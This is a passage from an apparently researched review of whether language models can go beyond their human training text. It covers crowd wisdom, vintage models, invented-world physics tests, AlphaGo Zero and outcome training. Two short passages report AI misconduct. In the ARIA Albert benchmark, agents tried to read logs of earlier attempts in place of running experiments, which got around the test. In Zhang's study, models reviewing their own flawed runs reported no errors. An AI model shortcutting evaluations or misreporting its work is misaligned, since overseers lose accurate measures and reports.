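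Lichess had noticed something similar with Maia, a family of chess programs trained to predict the moves of people in narrow rating bands. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reported that each version plays above the level of its training data, and compared playing the 1100 version to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

These models pass only the lowest of the three thresholds, the best source, and only because the researchers removed stronger players from the data. Many people are rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising gives no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". They also found that lowering the temperature improved several ordinary language models' scores on a reading comprehension test. That supports the mechanism but doesn't demonstrate transcendence, since nobody had scored the people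 who wrote the training text.

### Crowds that share their mistakes

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied facts rather than chess moves. They took a network of real facts, such as who holds which occupation, and replaced all the names with invented ones so that no model could have already read about them. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old language model, on paragraphs about these facts written by simulated experts.

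In the first experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right. For the rest, the expert believed a random alternative of the same type, such as the wrong country. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Proposition 1 predicts. The result is less surprising given that about 20 experts agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 contradict one another.

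This is a version of the wisdom of crowds. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between two options, each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Abreu and colleagues' experts could each be right much less than half the time and still benefit from this effect, because their errors were spread over many different wrong answers.

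As with the three almanacs, the difficult condition is independence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a trial all hear the same witnesses, so misleading evidence can fool them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. People usually become competent by learning from the same books and teachers, so they pick up the same mistakes.

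The cost of sharing mistakes is easy to calculate for numerical estimates. If n people's errors all have the same variance and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging the estimates leaves a fraction

1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ

of one person's error variance. As n grows, this approaches ρ. A correlation of 0.2 lets a large crowd remove 80% of the variance, but at 0.77 no crowd, however large, can remove more than 23%.

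The higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the human figures come from earlier work on other questions, and a surprising event raises the correlation by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

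Other tests of current models support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so using them won't necessarily make a vote more accurate.

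In these studies the voters are models, whereas in the theory they are the people who wrote the training text. The results are still relevant, because models trained on much the same text will probably repeat its popular mistakes. But the models also have similar designs and training methods, and these comparisons can't show how much each factor contributes to the mistakes they share.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A perfect imitator would divide its probability equally between the two. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced.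 When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%.

Proposition 1 rules out the extra nine points for a learner that can fit its data perfectly. Random errors may be too hard for a real network to predict, so it may shift some of their probability to the right answer. But the effect is small, and models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not show it on the same problems. Krestnikov first argued that networks favor whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but he withdrew the claim after two of his own control experiments contradicted it.

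When the false rule was consistent, the model's preference depended mostly on how many solutions followed it. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which words were consistently replaced, such as every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text did not favor the originals.

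The truth did slightly beat one consistent false rule, and he has no explanation for it. His largest models had about three billion parameters, so the experiments don't settle what happens at commercial scale. But they make it unlikely that predicting text alone is enough to filter out a false theory that most authors accept.

### Copying the right people

A model can give some people more weight than others. Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, but real authors choose their subjects. Abreu and colleagues call the resulting advantage skill selection.

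A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. If the questions are divided equally between the fields, both score 70% overall. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 would score 70% too. But if the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text about cryptography, the imitator would beat them both, because it would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time.

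Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts a and b, this kind of transcendence requires

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where rₐ(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x and g(a|x) is the probability that text about x came from a. Roughly, whoever is better on a subject has to write more of the text about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were also the better cryptographer, an imitator of both could not beat her this way, however much she wrote.

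To test the idea, they divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert some areas of expertise. They set each expert's overall knowledge at either 1% or 10% of the facts. The experts wrote mostly about what they knew, and the researchers could vary how strictly they did so. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels. It was more accurate when the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

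It is uncertain how well this describes the web. Lawyers surely write more about contract law than cryptographers do, but people with no training write a great deal about nutrition. A model could do better than counting words if it learned to recognise reliable authors, and some signs suggest that models do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources whose claims fitted the rest of the training data than from those whose claims conflicted with it. This resembles judging almanacs by their agreement with one another, though it happens during training, without anyone telling the model which sources to trust.

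This habit might help a model predict text if errors tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) looked at news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or less certain. Two false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model could therefore lower its prediction error by assigning a higher probability to a second false event after the first. But the labels are only a rough guide to which authors are unreliable, because an event also counts as false when a careful journalist reports that it didn't happen.

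Another way to avoid copying the average is to label the training data by quality. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, which was trained on records of attempts at a task, each labeled with how well it went. When asked for a very good result, it could do better than the best attempt in its data. The labels are a kind of recorded experience, because somebody had to find out how well each attempt worked.

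### Combining facts from different sources

With denoising and selection, the right answer to each question is somewhere in the training text. Abreu and colleagues' third route, skill generalization, covers questions that no expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which city a company is based in and another might know who that city's mayor is, but neither can name the mayor of the company's home city.

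The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both halves, so that it could learn the form of the question. On two-step questions whose halves came from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time. Guessing from simple patterns, such as which answer most often goes with the second relation, was right 20% of the time. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%.

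Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection. Once the model has written the city's name, it needs only the mayor's name, which some expert knew.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives a reason for caution about the 34%. The researchers taught several models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about people's spouses and birthplaces. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and could usually name the birthplace of someone's spouse if they reasoned step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

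The models didn't always fail. They could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, and often could if one was a real fact they had learned before. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

It isn't clear why Abreu and colleagues' model did better than chance with two invented facts. The number of examples may explain it, since their model was trained on 80,000 two-step facts and the models in the marriage experiment were trained on 450. Accuracy rose steadily as Abreu and colleagues added examples. For most practical purposes, the result with chain of thought matters more, because current models routinely reason in writing before they answer.

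A correct answer to one of these questions goes beyond the written record in a narrow sense, since it appears nowhere in the training text and no single source could have given it. It is still well within human reach, because anybody who read both sources could combine the two facts. The test also leaves out the hardest part of Swanson's work on fish oil, which was noticing that two facts were worth combining, because a question about the mayor of a company's home city already specifies which two to use.

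Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery". Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues claim that an imitator can invent an ability that none of its sources had.

### Inferring what scattered documents imply

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could infer something from thousands of documents that each contained only a small piece of evidence. The question came from a concern in AI safety that a model might be able to reconstruct a dangerous fact from hints even after developers remove it from the training text.

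In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No single statement identifies the place, but two distances narrow it down to at most two points on the globe, and a third usually settles which. The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any of the distances again or letting it reason in writing. The model named the right city 56% of the time on average.

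Other experiments tested whether models could find simple rules. A model that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write the function's definition, even one as arbitrary as x + 883, and could also compute its inverse. Models trained on individual coin flips learned something about how biased the coins were. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' stated probabilities pointed to the correct coin in 30 of 32 cases, although their direct answers were often wrong.

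The ability was unreliable. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did badly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They thought 2024's models were unlikely to manage the more complicated inferences that would matter for safety, and said they had built special datasets to bring the ability out.

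GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, which suggests that the inference happened during training. It could not write out its reasoning in this test either, so the result doesn't show that prompting is worse in general.

Treutlein and colleagues' experiments are a small version of the thought experiment about Tycho Brahe's journal. The model's answers technically go beyond the written record, because no document said that City 50337 was Paris. But the researchers had made up that name for a city the model had already read about many times. The model only had to recognise Paris from unfamiliar evidence, which a person with a map could also have done. Kepler's achievement was partly similar, since Greek geometers had described the ellipse long before him, but his data had not been designed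 to reveal one.

Later work has found models drawing broader conclusions from narrow training, some of them wrong. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code could report that its code was insecure without having been told. They also found that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it were living in that century. That would be a sensible guess about whoever wrote the names, but it is wrong about the world the model is used in.

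In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that good inferences and invented facts come from the same mechanism. During fine-tuning, a network can learn from a few examples to associate one fact with another, whether the first causes the second or the two merely appear together. They reproduced this in a single-layer network.

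## Tests on knowledge the training text could not contain

A model that works out that "City 50337" is Paris has already read about Paris many times. To test whether a model can find something that its training text did not contain, researchers can train it only on text from before a chosen date and ask about a later discovery. They call such a language model a vintage model. The discovery is now known, so the answer is easy to mark, and the model should never have read it.

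Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in early 2026. A system would learn everything people knew before 1911, then try to produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's contributions to physics, supports the idea. A model that passed would go beyond the written record of 1911 but not beyond human ability, since Einstein developed the theory without AI.

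In a stricter design, sometimes called an Einstein test, outside experts would choose the breakthrough after the developers had submitted their system. The experts would assemble what people knew before the breakthrough and describe the problem scientists faced. The system could also ask them for the result of any experiment that was feasible at the time. That rule is fair to a system meant to do science, but a success would no longer show what a model can do with testimony alone.

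Training a model from scratch is expensive. Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is cheaper, but according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But a current model might still recognise a discovery, as a physicist would.

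### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest vintage models so far, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

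The twin did better on most standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge, and the two models scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain much of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

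To study foresight, they measured how much later events surprised the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where B is the length of the text in bytes (a byte is roughly one character). A higher number means that the model found the text harder to predict. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

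*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) makes a similar comparison for several vintage models. The talkie base model scored 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and about 1.6 on later text, roughly equivalent to giving each correct character a probability of 45% before the cutoff and 33% after it. The second score is 1.41 times the first. The ratio is 1.42 for Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training text ends in 2023.

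The lowest ratio, 1.19, belongs to a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 (Grigorian and Yaghoobian 2026, *TimeCapsule*). It scored 1.65 on text from its own period, much worse than talkie did, so it had less accuracy to lose, and the low ratio doesn't mean it is better at predicting the future. When it had to explain a computer, it called the machine a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian value such answers as clues to how Victorians thought.

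A model's surprise at later text is a poor measure of its ability to discover things, because new names, new words and a different prose style make that text harder to predict. A model could assign a very low probability to a sentence about an invention and still be able to work out the invention from a description of the problem.

Levine and colleagues' programming test comes closer to measuring a new ability. They gave vintage models problems in Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991, along with a few Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as one adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

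In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copied the example with small random changes would also sometimes change that sign, and 100 attempts give it many chances to do so. A solution that comes up in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100.

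The researchers hoped to release a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest vintage models.

### Leaks, tutors and leading questions

Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's proposal with his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave the model four physics problems and reported partial successes, but he thought they showed less than they might seem to.

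One good reason for that caution is that whoever writes the prompt knows which observations turned out to matter. In the version of the test that Shalyt and colleagues describe, the model receives observations from before relativity and conditions that a consistent theory has to meet. Suppose the prompt's writer reports that the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal depends on the colour of the light and not on its brightness, and then asks what this implies about light. Physicists in the early 1900s had to pick that result out of many other puzzles. The answer that light comes in particles wouldn't be much of a discovery either, because Isaac Newton had defended a particle theory of light two centuries earlier and the model's training text could have included that theory.

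Later text can also leak into the training data. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and old books can come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal clearly got into an earlier, smaller version of talkie. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks may hardly affect an average over thousands of questions, but one modern preface to an old physics book could spoil a test with a single famous answer.

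Modern models also help to train vintage ones. A base model isn't good at answering questions, so Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses, and trained it again on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using modern models shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After this process, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Testing the base model avoids this problem, but its answers are harder to interpret, and a modern judge already familiar with the theory being tested for may read it into a vague sentence.

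These problems make a success less convincing, and the small size of vintage models makes a failure less convincing too. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 60 times as much text as talkie and 700 times as much as GPT-1900. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, gives an idea of how much this limits vintage models. When the benchmark scored the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers, the talkie base model did best in every category. But when models had to write their own answers to knowledge questions, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If a model can't reliably state facts about the past, its failure to discover relativity is weak evidence about what testimony allows.

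A larger vintage model would help, but the supply of historical text limits how capable it could be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would still be far weaker than current models, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less text to train on.

### The argument that language models can't jump

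In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a much larger language model would also fail Hassabis's test. The argument relies on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case: all the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white. Induction infers the rule from cases: these beans are from the bag and are white, so all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction guesses at an explanation: all the beans in the bag are white and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag. Zahavy also uses "abduction" for inventing a new rule to explain something surprising, which is the kind of abduction a new theory needs.

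Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but that neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity. Induction needs observations that the old theory gets wrong. Newton's theory of gravity was so accurate that its only known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction starts from axioms, and physics did not yet have the right ones.

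Zahavy therefore attributes the theory to a "jump" from experience to new axioms. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist inside a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, whatever they are made of, so they seem to fall as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. According to Zahavy, he reached this conclusion by simulating physical sensations, which a system that only manipulates words can't do. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI system could act and observe the results.

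Zahavy concedes that a current model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also have caught the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed the theory by two years.

These concessions make 1911 an awkward cutoff for Hassabis's test. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything in print before 1911 could read about the idea that Zahavy considers hardest to reach, though it would still have to find the connection with curved spacetime. A test of the jump would need an earlier cutoff, such as the one Hla chose.

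The point about missing data is a good objection to the theory that scientific discovery consists only of compressing observations. It is weaker evidence that a language model couldn't have found the equivalence principle, because the facts Einstein combined were in print, including that all bodies fall at the same rate. His recollections describe how he combined them, but they can't show that this was the only way. Zahavy also says that a model could search the scientific literature for contradictions, such as the one between Newton's mechanics and the constant speed of light. A model that found one would have a reason to revise a theory even if the theory's predictions were accurate.

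*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) addresses the claim about sensations, which implies that no system working only with symbols can make a scientific abduction. A single documented case is enough to refute that claim, and the paper presents one. It acknowledges that one episode can't show how often or how reliably models do this, or whether they can do it on their own.

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), models had to solve problems whose stated constraints ruled out the usual answer and left only one correct alternative. Several models found it, so models are not confined to the most familiar pattern. However, the models were given the constraints, while Einstein had to decide for himself which principles to keep. The paper divides a jump into four steps and tests only the first two.

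*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) agrees with Zahavy but uses a different example. By 1900, measurements of the radiation from hot objects had clearly contradicted classical physics, so Max Planck had plenty of prediction error to work with. He still had to propose a physical possibility that the old theory did not contain. The example is useful because with general relativity it is hard to tell whether the obstacle was a shortage of data or of concepts.

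Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy about Einstein's method but see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks, such as calculus or quantum theory's mathematical language. As of July 2026, they could list AI contributions of the first two kinds but none of the third. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which ones will turn out to be worth years of work. Great physicists make this judgment by intuition and rarely write down how, so models have little text to learn it from. They add that developers train models to favor the consensus, whereas a revolutionary theory looks wrong until the consensus changes.

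This is a more plausible obstacle than the lack of a body. It resembles the problem with early lasers, whose published diagrams left out a habit that successful builders had. It also suggests a different remedy. Shalyt and colleagues propose a "theory-building sandbox" where AI systems can invent principles, derive the consequences with algebra software, and discard ideas that prove inconsistent. A system could then develop judgement by trying things, without anyone having to write it down.

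*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats the need for a check more formally. It assumes that undiscovered truths lie on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and derives a bound on the ratio of discoveries to false guesses that a model can expect on that frontier. A model that goes beyond its text will also make false guesses, and it needs more than the text to tell them from discoveries.

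### Worlds with different laws

Another way to rule out recall is to invent a world whose laws appear in no book and see whether a current model can discover them. This avoids the weakness of vintage models, but current models are trained on outcomes as well as text, so their successes can't show what testimony alone would have achieved.

Zhang (2026, not the Zhang of the chess experiments) let models use only reasoning in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and could not ask for more. They had to propose rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session, in which the model saw only its earlier answers. A run passed only if the first three stages were all correct, and in the first two worlds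 the rules also had to be well organised as a set.

In the first world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. A steady push therefore produces a steady speed, and objects stop as soon as the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is where it belongs. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. Zhang ran each model five times in each world, and this many runs passed:

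| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force = mass × velocity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The totals understate how well the models found laws. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right in all five runs, but failed three because its list of rules was redundant or poorly organised. Without the requirement for good organisation, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. Gemini's failures were more serious because it reintroduced the ordinary law of motion in four of its five runs, despite observations that contradicted it.

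Some of the failures in Aristotle's world are debatable. Zhang banned terms from modern physics, and a model broke the rule even if it mentioned a banned idea only to reject it. One Claude run failed because it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, which is impossible in Aristotle's theory. The model probably could not have worked that out from a list of everyday observations. Aristotle's physics is also in the training text, usually with an explanation of why it is wrong, so this world tests a model's ability to set aside what it has read more than its ability to discover something new.

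Decay World gives clearer evidence of a weakness. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount. The most common error was to treat energy as the decaying quantity and derive everything else from it, although energy did not appear in the observations. The models could describe the new law in words and then use familiar physics when they calculated. In Decay World, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks by 1% per second, so a 10-centimetre swing falls to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If the energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would be about 6.1 centimetres, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

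The score of zero is partly a result of the marking. Each run included four numerical predictions, and a model with a 62% chance of getting each one right would get all four right only about 14% of the time, if its errors were independent. In each world, when the models reviewed their own runs that contained errors, they also reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test that allowed experiments. In Albert, the system tested, one copy of a language model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment using simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, which covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules, which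 ARIA has kept secret so that they don't end up in future training text.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of the chemistry rules and all the causal ones. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any other world, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini at most about 16. Newer models did much better than those released six months earlier.

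ARIA's scoring is lenient in ways that Zhang's is not. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule on each run would get a perfect score about 70% of the time. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by proposing many, although partly correct rules didn't count. Even so, ARIA set out to test the view that models can only uncover simple variations on rules they have already seen, and finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry is strong evidence against it.

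The two studies used different worlds, models and marking, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed to experiments. Neither study ran the same model in the same world with and without the instruments. That comparison would be simple to make and would measure how much a model gains from choosing its own observations.

In some early runs, Albert's agents found logs from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA points out that this is reasonable, since old logs are useful evidence, but it defeats the purpose of the test. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

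ARIA's second benchmark, Alloy, also allows experiments but has no laws for the model to state. A model mixes 40 base compounds to make the best possible material, and each experiment lowers its score. ARIA ran four models 50 times in each of several set-ups and found that letting them write programs or keep notes on good strategies between runs helped surprisingly little. A model can do well on Alloy by finding a good mixture without understanding why it works, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about discovery than the five worlds are.

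Zhang and ARIA both told the models to look for rules. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) removes that hint. Its models could explore simulated scenes and run experiments, but nobody told them that some physical laws were different or gave them a research question. They had to notice anomalies and decide to investigate. Some models observed anomalies but did not pursue them. Others ran experiments but identified the altered laws only in part, without establishing when they applied.

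## Experiments comparing training on human data with training on outcomes

Tests in invented worlds show what finished models can work out, but not which part of their training made it possible. A more direct method is to train two systems that are as alike as possible, one on human examples and the other on outcomes, and compare them. The best-known such comparison comes from the board game Go.

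### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of skilled human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won by 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

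AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability p, and estimates the final result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The share of its exploration that goes to each move, π, is usually a better guide to good play than p. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the actual result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

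(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. (The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages overfitting.) The second term is the cross-entropy loss from pre-training, but the target is the choice of the program's own search instead of a person's words. That choice improves as the network gets better at predicting who will win.

The 100–0 score overstates what self-play contributed, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 rating points each, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same network design and learning algorithm, but started from human games and used some hand-written features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to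 11.

In the paper's most careful comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within a day of starting to train. The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, so one trained on professional games might have played better. Even so, the result shows that a network can be better at predicting expert moves and still play worse, as Proposition 1 would suggest.

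AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn early. A teacher who judged its skill by its grasp of ladders would have badly underestimated it.

The designers gave AlphaGo Zero the symmetries of the board, along with the rules and a scoring method, which let it try out any move and find out who won. Search during play also mattered. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

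### Does human data set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton say that developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They also argue that a model that imitates people inherits the errors in their thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton say a system that can't run such tests would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

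AlphaGo started from human games and still beat the best human players, so human data need not hold back a system that later learns from outcomes. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's position, since they object to relying on imitation alone.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, applies Yudkowsky's point about prediction to medicine. A model has to predict the level of ammonia in a patient's blood from the symptoms, while a doctor only has to copy it down. The article concludes that training on human text does not fundamentally limit a model.

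This is a good answer to the claim that models can learn only people's opinions. It is less effective against the example from 5,000 years ago, because a model trained on the texts of that time would have had few measurements to predict and no way to get more. The article also concedes that Go is much simpler than the real world, and it takes no position on whether language models will learn enough to automate science. Silver and Sutton similarly acknowledge that earlier self-taught systems mastered simulations with clear rewards but never went on to solve open-ended problems in the real world.

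### How outcome training works for language models

Outcome training for language models usually starts from a base model, so it builds on what the model learned from human testimony. The model writes several solutions, often eight or sixteen, to a problem such as a question from a mathematics competition. A verifier checks each final answer, or runs the code if the task is to write a program. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0.

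Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The score of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these scores. The updated model then tries more problems. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

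The check provides very little information. A solution may be thousands of tokens long, but the verdict on it provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only when the model is right half the time. If the model is right 2% of the time, a verdict provides 0.14 bits on average. The verdict also doesn't identify which step went wrong, so a mistaken step in a solution that reaches the right answer gets the same credit as the good steps.

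An expert's worked solution contains far more information than a verdict on a model's attempt. But the verdict applies to the model's own work, including any mistakes that no author has made or warned against. Developers can also get more verdicts as long as they have the resources to run more attempts.

In most of the mathematics experiments, the verifier checks the model's answer against an existing answer key, so these experiments are better evidence about what practice adds than about what a model could learn from the world.

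### What base models can do in many attempts

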